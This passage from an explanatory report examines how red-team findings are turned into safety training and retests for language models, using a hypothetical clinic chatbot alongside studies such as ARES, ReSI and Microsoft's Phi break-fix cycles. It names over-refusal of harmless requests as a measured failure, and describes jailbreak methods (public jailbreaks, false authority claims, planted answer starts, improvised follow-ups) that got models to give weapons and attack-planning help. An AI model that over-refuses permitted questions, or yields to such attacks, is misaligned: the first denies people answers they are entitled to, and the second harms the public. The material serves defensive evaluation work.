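Researchers call this likelihood displacement. *Suan* (2026) traces it to a form that the gradients (the directions in which training moves the parameters) take in most methods of this type. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) found that it can make safety training counterproductive. When the researchers used DPO to teach models to refuse unsafe requests, probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. One small model, Gemma-2B-it, initially refused to explain how terrorists could infiltrate a government agency but complied after the training.

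The researchers prevented this by scoring how similar the two answers in each pair are in the model's internal representation, and discarding some pairs based on that score. For example, the clinic's pharmacist might copy the harmful answer and change only "two tablets" to "one tablet". Such a pair may work poorly for DPO, even though it looks ideal to a person.

The labels also have to be right. A general rater might prefer the harmful answer about the tablets because it sounds friendly and confident. *Suan* describes a variant called SafeDPO, which adds a safety label to each answer. If the preferred answer is unsafe and the rejected one is safe, the method swaps them. A pharmacist's safety label could therefore correct the rater's mistake.

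### Harmless look-alikes and ordinary data

If every training example about two tablets ends with advice to call the clinic, the model may start to give that advice whenever a patient mentions two tablets. Including harmless look-alikes, such as the question about taking two prescribed tablets with food, counters this. That question should get a direct answer, so the model has to learn what makes the other question dangerous.

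Including ordinary data, such as arithmetic problems and general instructions, helps the model keep its abilities during retraining, because every training step changes parameters that it also uses for other tasks.

Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ARES*, measured what happens when either ingredient is missing. They retrained a small open model, Qwen3-1.7B, on successful attacks, with and without each type of extra data:

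| Training data | Safe answers to harmful requests (StrongREJECT) | Harmless requests refused (XSTest) | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks, look-alikes and ordinary data | 97% | 10% | 56% |
| Without ordinary data | 96% | 14% | 51% |
| Without look-alikes | 99% | 19% | 54% |

The model trained without look-alikes had the best safety score of the three, but it refused almost twice as many harmless requests as the model trained on the full mixture. An owner who compared only safety scores would have chosen the version least useful to patients.

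### Microsoft's "break-fix" cycle

Microsoft trained its Phi-3 models, which it released in 2024, in repeated rounds of attack and repair. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* describes five stages:

1. Microsoft collects safety data. Some comes from public datasets, with many of the answers rewritten by GPT-4, and some consists of new examples based on the red team's reports.
2. It mixes this data with ordinary preference data and trains the model, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with DPO.
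3. It tests several versions for safety and general quality, and picks the best as release candidates.
4. The red team attacks the candidates.
5. Microsoft identifies the remaining weaknesses, which determine what data it collects for the next round.

The red team worked independently of the people who trained the model, and its harm categories did not always match those in the training data. These differences made the team more likely to find problems the trainers had overlooked. The team also considered questions benchmarks rarely cover, such as whether the model might give dangerous advice and whether users would trust it.

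The team imagined attackers at two levels of skill, and tested each with single messages and with conversations:

| Attacker | Single message | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Low-skilled | Asks directly for harmful content | Keeps asking over several messages, with GPT-4 as the attacker |
| Intermediate | Disguises the request with an encoding or a publicly known jailbreak | Gets the model to agree to a series of requests first, or escalates gradually |

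The team automated much of this with PyRIT, checked the scores by hand, and carried out the intermediate conversations manually.

After several rounds, the models gave 75% fewer harmful responses on average than versions without the safety training. Microsoft measured this on prompts its red team had used, and the team's findings had guided the training, so some of the improvement may be specific to those prompts. If OpenAI trained a model on the clinic's 400 probes and failures on those probes fell from 60 to 15, the clinic would see the same 75% drop but wouldn't know how the model handled a drug that none of the probes mentioned.

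The figure also doesn't show that the repeated rounds were necessary. Microsoft says the cycle reduced many more risks than a single round of fine-tuning typically can, but the figure compares several rounds with none. It also doesn't include the harmless requests that the models learned to refuse.

Later tests found weaknesses that the cycle had not fixed. Fluent speakers attacked Phi-3.5-MoE, a multilingual successor, in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. The model usually refused direct requests, but role-play over several messages got it to produce sexual and violent content, fake news and hate speech in all four languages. It also often refused in English when the request was in another language, so the clinic's Polish patient might not understand the refusal. Microsoft warns that safety training in English may transfer less well to languages with less training data.

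Microsoft kept the approach for its next model, Phi-4. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-week exercise in which the red team posed as both average and adversarial users. The red team found several risky behaviours, which Microsoft addressed with further rounds of safety training.

In Microsoft's own tests, 7.3% of jailbreak conversations with Phi-4 had a harmful result, compared with 11.1% for the Phi-3 model of the same size. But when continuing harmful text, Phi-4 produced moderately or severely harmful output 3.6% of the time, compared with 1.0% for the Phi-3 model. The two models differ in much more than their safety training, so that training may not have caused either change.

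### Why a faulty reward model teaches the wrong lesson

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Suppose the reward model gives the friendly answer that approves two tablets an 8 and the pharmacist's careful answer a 5. Training will then push the model towards the dangerous answer. Adding more questions about double doses would make this worse, because each one could reward the same mistake again.

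ARES looks for failures in both models. A third model, which its makers call the Safety Mentor, builds a harmful request from a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic, and writes a harmful answer and a safe answer to go with it. A judge rates the tested model's own answer for harm, while the reward model scores the two prepared answers. The results determine what needs repair:

| | Reward model prefers the safe answer | Reward model is fooled |
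|---|---|---|
| Tested model answers safely | Nothing | The reward model |
| Tested model answers harmfully | The tested model | Both |

The Safety Mentor becomes more likely to use combinations that expose failures in later attacks. For example, if requests from a supposed medical researcher work well, it writes more of them.

Liang and colleagues first fix the reward model by training it on pairs it had scored wrongly, along with general data and harmless look-alikes. They then use the reward model to train the other model.

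Their results support repairing both. When they retrained the model with the original reward model, 86% of its answers to HarmBench's harmful requests were safe, compared with 95% when they made both repairs. The version with both repairs also used more examples (4,000 instead of 3,000), but another with both repairs and only 2,000 examples reached 91%, so the amount of data can't explain the whole difference.

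The Safety Mentor found vulnerabilities at a rate of 63.5% in the original system and 4.3% in a second round of attacks on the repaired one. This 93% drop was measured with the same attack method that supplied the training data. On HarmBench, which ARES did not generate, unsafe answers fell by 80%, from 25% to 5%. The improvement therefore extends beyond the Safety Mentor's own attacks, although it is smaller on HarmBench.

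All the attacks were single, text-only messages, and Liang and colleagues note that such attacks may miss rare problems in long conversations. They tested only one small model. The 4.3% is a rate per attack by this attacker, and a better one might find more failures.

Liang and colleagues describe most of the remaining failures as ambiguous cases, where the line between help and harm is subjective. They argue that trying to remove all of these failures would make the model too cautious. This is reasonable for a general chatbot, but at a clinic, ambiguous questions like the one about a second tablet may be the ones that matter most. The Safety Mentor's attacks don't include honest questions from patients, because they consist of requests written to be harmful.

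### Automated rounds with a test for acceptance

*ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang et al., 2026) automates both the attacks and the choice of training method. In each round, programs attack the current model, and the system keeps the attacks that succeed. It then runs small trials that combine different sets of attacks with different training methods. It uses the best combinations for full training, and GPT-4o helps adjust them when the results are poor.

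One method trains the model to criticise its own answers and judge whether they are safe. Another uses supervised fine-tuning on harmful requests paired with similar-looking harmless ones. A third uses reinforcement learning to reward safe answers, but an answer to a harmless request earns the reward only if it also complies fully.

A new version replaces the current one only if it passes what Zheng and colleagues call a gate. Attacks must succeed less often than before, and compliance with harmless requests and accuracy in following instructions must each stay within three percentage points of the original model's score. Comparing with the original matters because a limit of three points below the previous version would let losses build up from round to round. If several versions pass, the one with the largest safety gain replaces the current version. If none passes, the process stops.

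The process ended for all four models in the study because no further version passed. The attacks came from a public collection, WildJailbreak, and from three programs named DARWIN, JailbreakSkill and MAGIC.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | WildJailbreak and DARWIN | JailbreakSkill | None accepted |
| Ministral 3 14B | WildJailbreak and DARWIN | MAGIC | None accepted |
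| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | WildJailbreak | JailbreakSkill | DARWIN and JailbreakSkill |
| Safin-1 | WildJailbreak | None accepted | |

The mixture of data changed too. DeepSeek's first two rounds each used 5,447 harmful examples and 1,273 harmless ones, while the third used 2,381 harmful and 4,339 harmless. Ordinary tasks made up a fifth of the examples each time. Abdin and colleagues report that safety data and examples meant to discourage fabricated facts together made up 1% to 5% of each DPO stage for Phi-4. Those stages had to improve the model's general abilities, whereas ReSI was used to repair finished models.

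Zheng and colleagues report the main test scores for the start and end of each run, so the contribution of each round is unknown:

| Model | Rounds accepted | WildJailbreak attack success | X-Teaming attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2 | 11.05% → 0.45% | 80.50% → 16.98% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 2 | 85.15% → 2.60% | 100% → 27.67% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3 | 35.15% → 0.70% | 98.74% → 37.74% |
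| Safin-1 | 1 | 2.10% → 0.35% | 64.78% → 43.40% |

The X-Teaming column is the better evidence because X-Teaming adapts its attacks over a conversation, and Zheng and colleagues did not use it for training or for choosing between versions. WildJailbreak's test requests are separate from its training requests but resemble them. X-Teaming still succeeded on more than a quarter of its targets against three of the four retrained models.

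The judge may make all these figures look better than they are. It rates answers from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counts as a successful attack. An answer that contains explicitly prohibited content but doesn't fully satisfy the request gets a 4, so it counts as a defence. The same judge selected the successful attacks for training.

In Qwen's second round, JailbreakSkill's attacks did best in the small trials, but the gate rejected the version fully trained on them. That version followed the instructions in only 46 of 50 prompts, down from 49 for the original model. The system then trained it further with reinforcement learning, and the result followed the instructions in 48 prompts and passed. H-CoT attacks, which hijack the model's reasoning, succeeded on 4% of requests after this step, compared with 26% before it.

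The rejected and accepted versions were therefore only two prompts apart on instruction following. With only 50 prompts, a version could easily pass or fail by chance. These prompts also overlap with the study's final test, so the final instruction-following scores are not fully independent of the selection.

### Narrow learning, over-refusal and lost ability

A model can learn to resist the attacks in its training data without becoming much safer against others. Zheng and colleagues trained Ministral with A3, an automated method that pairs harmful and harmless requests. This cut the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks from 85.15% to 20.35%, but X-Teaming still succeeded on 152 of its 159 targets, down from all 159. Someone who tested only WildJailbreak attacks would have thought the training worked well. ReSI, which trained on a wider range of attacks, reduced X-Teaming's successes to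 44.

Over-refusal can return even when the process is designed to prevent it. In *Safin-1.5* (2026), a team from the same laboratory in Shanghai applied ReSI to a modified Safin-1 that let the team remove dangerous knowledge about biology and cyberattacks. The success rate of H-CoT attacks fell from 64% to 14%. However, the share of harmless XSTest requests that the model answered in full also fell, from 95.20% to 86.80%, so it refused 33 of 250 at least in part, up from 12.

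The paper's main comparison makes this 8.4-point loss look like only 1.6 points, because it compares Safin-1.5 with the unmodified Safin-1, which answered 88.40% of the harmless requests. ReSI's standard gate would reject an 8.4-point drop if it showed up in the gate's small sample. Either the sample missed much of the loss or the team used a different limit.

Training can also damage abilities that have nothing to do with safety. After ReSI, Ministral's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, fell from 141 correct answers (71.21%) to 131 (66.16%). Part of that drop could be chance, since it comes from a single run, but the model also lost 3.3 points on a general-knowledge test with 1,000 questions. The gate couldn't detect these losses because it didn't test knowledge.

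A clinic would worry more about a loss of instruction following. When the Safin team trained its modified model with A3 instead of ReSI, the share of prompts whose instructions it followed fell from 92.61% to 72.46%. The clinic's system message is a set of instructions, so a model that refused more attacks but followed instructions less reliably could give patients worse advice than before. The tests therefore need to include the application's own instructions, which the model's owner has never seen.

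### When only the model's owner can retrain it

The clinic can't retrain OpenAI's model for everyone, but it can do much of the preparation. Along with the record of the double dose, it could send the pharmacist's better answer, several variants of the question, and similar questions that are harmless. OpenAI's bounty programme asks for discrete steps to fix a problem, and a set of training examples comes closer to that than a complaint about bad advice.

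The clinic should build these examples from its testers' probes, since using messages from patients would require the patients' consent. It should also state whether OpenAI may train on the material, and withhold some variants so that it can test the next version on examples the model hasn't seen.

Public accounts describe how companies have used some reports in training, but the testers worked for the company or had a formal arrangement with it. Microsoft used data based on its red team's reports for supervised fine-tuning or DPO, whichever worked better. OpenAI trained its classifiers further in response to the UK AI Security Institute's reports, which improved the filters but not necessarily the model.

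A customer's report may not follow the same path, because opening a support case doesn't commit the provider to train on the example. The provider may reasonably leave out a report if it can't reproduce the failure or if the report conflicts with its general policy on medical advice. The clinic should ask whether its report led to new training data and, if so, which model version will be trained on it.

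With an open-weight model, the clinic could do the training itself, and the cost need not be prohibitive. Liang and colleagues ran the whole ARES process on their small model in about 13 hours, on one rented server with eight graphics processors. Zheng and colleagues trained much larger models using LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Some providers also let customers fine-tune a private copy of a hosted model, and the clinic could ask whether its own provider does.

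The clinic would then be responsible for the side effects. It would need harmless requests that resemble the dangerous ones, ordinary data, and someone other than the trainer to attack the retrained model. It would also have to be careful with training unrelated to safety. *Safin-1.5* cites earlier research showing that even one round of fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training. If the clinic fine-tuned a model on its leaflets just to match their friendly tone, the model could become more likely to approve the double dose.

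## Retesting, and whether repairs last

A repair can fix only the failures that prompted it, and it can spoil answers that used to be good. To check for both problems, testers need three sets of questions. The regression set contains questions that caused past failures, which testers run again after every change. Fresh probes are new questions that testers write after the repair to see whether it also works on unseen failures. Harmless requests show how many good answers the repair has spoiled.

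Suppose the clinic retests its application with the custom category and the revised system message in place. It reruns all 400 old probes, adds 400 fresh ones and repeats its 500 harmless questions. The invented results are:

| Test set | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| 400 old probes | 44 failures (11%) | 8 failures (2%) |
| 400 fresh probes | Not run | 20 failures (5%) |
| 500 harmless questions | 10 refusals (2%) | 30 refusals (6%) |

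### What each figure means

After the repair, the clinic reran all the old probes. Of the 44 that had failed, 82% now pass, and all 356 that had passed still do. Rerunning only the failures would not have shown whether the repair had caused new ones.

Rerunning only the failures would also have made the repair look more effective than it was. The chatbot's answers vary, so a probe's failure is partly due to chance. If each of the 44 failed probes had a four-in-five chance of failing on any run, about nine would pass the second time without any repair. In the full set, chance changes results in both directions, because some probes that passed the first time fail the second.

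Testers need to retest a failure several times before closing its record. The unrepaired chatbot failed on the question about the tablets three times in ten, so it would pass a single retest about 70% of the time, but ten in a row only about 3% of the time.

The chatbot failed 5% of the fresh probes, two and a half times its failure rate on the old ones, and chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. We would expect such a gap from a repair made by people who had read the old failures. Patients' questions won't be limited to the old probes, so the 5% rate is the better guide to how the chatbot will handle difficult questions from them.

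The figure is only as reliable as the probes. Someone who hasn't seen the repair should write them, using the same eight harms and the same definitions of failure. They should start from new situations, because rewording an old probe produces nearly the same test.

Even then, 5% doesn't measure how much the repair helped, because the fresh probes may be easier or harder than the old ones. The testers can check by running the fresh probes on the unrepaired version too. If that version fails 44 of them, the repair removed a little over half of the failures. If it fails only 24, the repair removed four failures, and most of the apparent improvement came from easier probes. The clinic therefore needs to keep a working copy of the unrepaired version.

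If one message in 200 resembles a probe, as assumed earlier, the repair would in the better case prevent about three failures in 10,000 messages, compared with the four to five estimated from the old probes. At that rate, it would block more than 130 harmless questions for each failure prevented, up from roughly 90.

The clinic can use fresh probes for this only once. After it reads the 20 failures and repairs them, the probes belong in the regression set, and the next round needs new ones. A colleague could write 800 probes at the start, split them at random and lock half away. The two halves would be equally hard on average, but the locked half wouldn't reflect anything testers learned in the meantime.

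The harmless questions are the same 500 as before, so the 20 extra refusals almost certainly come from the repair. A patient who asks whether to take her two prescribed tablets with food, and gets the clinic's telephone number instead, loses only a few minutes, but a refusal may seriously harm someone who asks which side effects mean she should stop a drug and call an ambulance. A pharmacist should read all 30 refused questions and move any where a refusal could hurt someone to the list of failures.

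### The release decision

The clinic has to decide whether the repaired chatbot is better than the old one, and whether it is good enough for patients. It is probably better, because it fails less often and most patients whose questions it wrongly refuses can still phone the clinic.

Whether the repaired model is good enough depends on limits that the clinic should set before it sees the results. Suppose it had decided to accept failures on at most 2% of probes, refusals of at most 2% of harmless questions, and no failures with a severity of 6 or 7. On the old probes alone, the model would have met the failure limit exactly. Its failure rate on the fresh probes is above 2%, and so is its refusal rate on harmless questions.

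So the clinic shouldn't let this version answer questions about medicines. It could use the chatbot for appointments, parking and opening hours, repair the remaining failures in another round, and have a nurse answer every question about medicines. It would also need to test whether the chatbot passes those questions on.

The clinic should relax the limits at this point only if it really thinks 5% is acceptable, writes down why, and has someone other than the project's manager agree. A close launch date would make relaxing them more tempting.

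### When to test again

A good result applies only to the configuration that the clinic tested. These changes should trigger a retest:

| Change | What might go wrong | What to run |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The new model answers requests that the old one declined | All three sets, including new fresh probes |
| Changed filter or threshold | A new agent gets the default setting instead of the stricter one | Graded samples, the regression set and the harmless questions |
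| New document | A leaflet gives advice that is wrong for some patients | The regression set, plus fresh and harmless questions on the leaflet's subject |
| New tool | The tool returns a web page with hidden instructions | The regression set, plus fresh probes that use the tool |
| Further fine-tuning | The model loses part of its safety training | All three sets, including new fresh probes |

A newer model can be less safe in some configurations. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, gave more harmful responses through the API than Fable 5 did. A clinic that upgraded without retesting would have wrongly assumed the newer model was safer.

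In February 2026, Microsoft reported that further training on very little data can remove a model's safety behaviour without making the model less useful. The company advises teams to run safety evaluations alongside the usual capability tests whenever they adapt a model.

The software around the model can also need fixing. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), by Microsoft's AI Red Team, describes an application whose outdated video-processing component could have let an attacker reach internal systems. The product's team fixed the flaw, which did not involve the model, by updating the component and cutting it off from the network.

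The provider may change something without the clinic noticing, so the clinic also needs to retest on a schedule. A program could run the regression set every week and alert a person when the number of failures rises. Writing new probes takes a pharmacist's time, so the clinic might do it every few months and before each release.

### A public attack that still worked

A test by the research organisation FAR.AI suggests that DeepSeek, a large Chinese developer, either had no regression set or released its open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro despite failures on it. The test is reported in *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, May 2026). The researchers tested the model's safeguards by sending it requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism through DeepSeek's own API.

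The model blocked every request that the researchers made directly. They then tried three kinds of attack, none of which needed advanced knowledge of machine learning:

| Attack | Attacker's effort | What the attacker must control | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak for an earlier model | About 15 minutes | The user's message | 100% |
| False claim of authority | About 45 minutes | The user's message and the system message | 99.6% |
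| Planted start of the answer | About 150 minutes | Both messages and the start of the answer | 99.6% |

Someone had written the first attack for DeepSeek-V3.2 and shared it on social media, and it worked on the new model unchanged. The model also kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding under attack, so its answers weren't vague or garbled, as they are with some jailbreaks.

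The public jailbreak is the most worrying of the three for a company that builds on the model, because all users of a finished application can type a message, but they normally can't edit the system message or write the start of the model's answer. Only a test of a particular application could show whether the attack would get past its own filters and instructions.

Struppek and colleagues don't give the number of requests or describe how they judged the answers, so the decimals in their results deserve little weight. The results are so close to 100% that the conclusion hardly depends on the decimals. The claim that the flaw was "completely unpatched" goes slightly beyond the evidence, because DeepSeek may have tried a repair that didn't work. The researchers acknowledge this possibility elsewhere in the post, which includes no reply from the company.

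Either way, one probe would have exposed the problem before release. The direct requests wouldn't have, since the model refused them all.

Struppek and colleagues point out that nobody can take back an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. DeepSeek could still add a filter to its own API, and a clinic that ran its own copy could install one, but someone who wanted the harmful answers would run a copy without it. The retest before an open-weight model's release therefore matters much more than any later one.

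### Covert tests of four chatbots

Gaps also remain in hosted products, whose owners can change them at any time. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini in spring 2026. It published the results that November as *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*. The developers didn't know about the tests, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*.

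GAO's investigators asked two of the chatbots for help with a bombing meant to kill many people, and the other two for help with an attack on the electrical grid. The requests triggered some safeguard in all four, such as a refusal, the removal of information or the suspension of an account. The investigators got around the safeguards with common techniques, and each chatbot gave them usable information in less than 12 hours. GAO withheld the prompts and did not reveal which chatbot produced which result.

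IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* reports that the plans included inaccurate maps, overlooked physical barriers and gave a date when the expected event wasn't taking place. GAO still judged them largely viable after consulting experts and visiting sites, though for safety reasons it didn't test every step.

*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on the report, describes how the investigators began with prewritten prompts based on published material, which failed on all four chatbots. They succeeded only when they improvised follow-ups to the chatbots' answers. A developer who retested with only such prewritten prompts would have passed all four.

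MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that GAO accepted several limits Anthropic raised: the tests covered one point in time, included too few trials for statistical significance and can't support a ranking of the chatbots. Anthropic also asked whether the chatbots offered any advantage over an ordinary internet search. GAO says the information wasn't new, but the chatbots assembled it in hours instead of weeks or months. That saving is an estimate, because GAO didn't run a controlled comparison. Even with these limits, the tests support the narrower finding that outsiders could still find gaps, in a day or two of work, in four widely used products whose makers had tested and repaired them many times.

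### The companies' replies as retests

All four companies told GAO that they had improved their safeguards or were continuing to do so. OpenAI went furthest, reviewing 325 of ChatGPT's responses and judging that three fell short of its current policy, according to Brinsa. It also gave the same prompts to a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more often and gave safer alternatives, according to IBTimes UK.

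The replay is a test on a regression set, and it has the same limits that the clinic found with its old probes. It is weaker than the clinic's test because the requests came from conversations, where each of the investigators' follow-ups responded to something the old model had written. If the new model answers the first message differently, the later messages no longer fit, and an investigator would have written others. OpenAI also ran the replay itself, and GAO did not verify it.

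Another problem with the count of three in 325 is that it suggests a failure rate of about 1%, yet GAO concluded that ChatGPT had provided information someone could use in an attack. Both can be true if the useful information was spread over many answers that each complied with the policy. A retest therefore needs to score whole conversations, because scoring answers one by one could miss the same failure again.

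A better check would be for GAO's investigators to retest the current versions with the same time limit, without having to reuse their old messages. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* quotes a letter in which Anthropic made a more modest request, for more detail so that it could reproduce the results and perhaps strengthen its safeguards. Without the prompts, a company can't add the failures to its regression set. It is sensible for GAO to keep the prompts from the public, but withholding them from the companies that have to make the repairs would be self-defeating.

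### Endless patching or rising costs

These results fit a pessimistic view of red teaming, in which developers fix reported failures and attackers move on to new ones. Language models accept an almost unlimited range of inputs, so there are always more failures to find. Training can make an output rarer but doesn't remove it, and Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a proof that some sufficiently long prompt will draw out any output the model has a chance of producing.

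Companies may also have weak reasons to keep retesting and repairing their models. In a separate briefing on malicious use, GAO observes that developers' incentives mainly reward better performance rather than better security. FedScoop quotes GAO's Kevin Walsh as saying that the products "are not fully in the control of the companies that are operating them".

Bullwinkel and colleagues accept most of the premises but draw a different conclusion. By October 2024, their team had tested more than 100 Microsoft products in over 80 operations, and one of their eight lessons is that securing AI systems will never be complete. They compare it with other computer security, where no system is foolproof and defenders try to make an attack cost more than it is worth. Repeated rounds of attack and repair raise that cost. A single round raises it less, partly because a repair can introduce new risks that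 only the next round will find.

Bullwinkel and colleagues compare today's prompt injections to the buffer overflow, a flaw that lets an attacker write data past the end of a program's memory space. Buffer overflows were a major problem in the early 2000s. Engineers never eliminated them, but largely contained them through several layers of defence and safer design. Bullwinkel and colleagues believe the same will happen with prompt injections. The comparison is weak in one respect, because engineers could define a buffer overflow exactly and build tools and languages to prevent it, while nobody has an equally exact definition of a harmful answer.

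They also admit that most models were cheap to jailbreak when they wrote, in January 2025. More recent figures show that jailbreaking can be expensive. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models, tested under identical conditions. The highest estimate was more than a hundred times the lowest. The testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were far cheaper to break.

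Claude and ChatGPT failed GAO's tests in the spring and did well in FAR.AI's in July, but this doesn't show that their safeguards improved in between. GAO needed only one successful conversation about a conventional attack, while FAR.AI was looking for a method that worked reliably on the subjects that developers guard most heavily. The models were probably different too.

The leaderboard shows that some developers can make attacks expensive, but not that repeated repairs are the reason. The difference could come from better design, such as filters that check a whole exchange, and a pessimist might say that patching can't produce such a redesign. In 2025, Anthropic redesigned a safeguard instead of blocking one encoded attack. That case falls somewhere between patching and redesign, since a report from testers led to the change.

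The first person to break a model may spend weeks, but once the method is public, the next person needs about 15 minutes, as with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Making attacks harder to find therefore protects users only if the developer blocks published attacks quickly and keeps them blocked.

### Evidence that could settle it

The two sides make different predictions about fresh probes. Suppose the clinic goes through three more rounds of testing and repair, with 400 fresh probes each time. These invented figures show what each side would expect:

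| Failures | After this repair | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 400 probes | 8 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Fresh probes, if each repair fixes only what testers found | 20 | 21 | 19 | 20 |
| Fresh probes, if repairs carry over to new cases | 20 | 12 | 7 | 4 |

The first row would be the same under either view, so a company that publishes only its results on old probes hasn't given evidence for either. Reports should also show how often the chatbot refuses harmless questions, because a chatbot that refuses more each round would also produce the bottom row.

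Published studies rarely include such a series. Microsoft's figure for Phi-3 and the main scores in the ReSI study compare only the start and end of the process.

For deliberate attacks, the equivalent measure is how much time or money a new team needs to break each successive version of a product. The teams should have similar skills and the same budget, and the results should include teams that gave up, since leaving them out would make the product look easier to break than it is. FAR.AI could collect much of this data by repeating its leaderboard for every new version.

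Attackers' tools also improve. If an attack still costs $14,000 after a year in which better tools have halved the work, the repairs have helped even though the cost hasn't changed. To detect this, the same team would have to attack the old version again with the new tools. This is a larger version of the clinic's test of the unrepaired chatbot, and for hosted models the developer would have to keep old versions available to testers.

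A third useful series would record how long known attacks keep working. Without describing the attacks, a developer could publish the date each failure was reported, the date it was repaired and whether it reappeared in a later version. If old failures kept coming back, as the public jailbreak did at DeepSeek, even the patching would be incomplete.

Making jailbreaks more expensive does little for the clinic's main problem. The patient who asked about her tablets wasn't attacking the chatbot, and she got the dangerous answer on her first try. Bullwinkel and colleagues think that harmful content is probably worse when an innocent user triggers it than when an attacker extracts it, and note that most safety research assumes an attacker.
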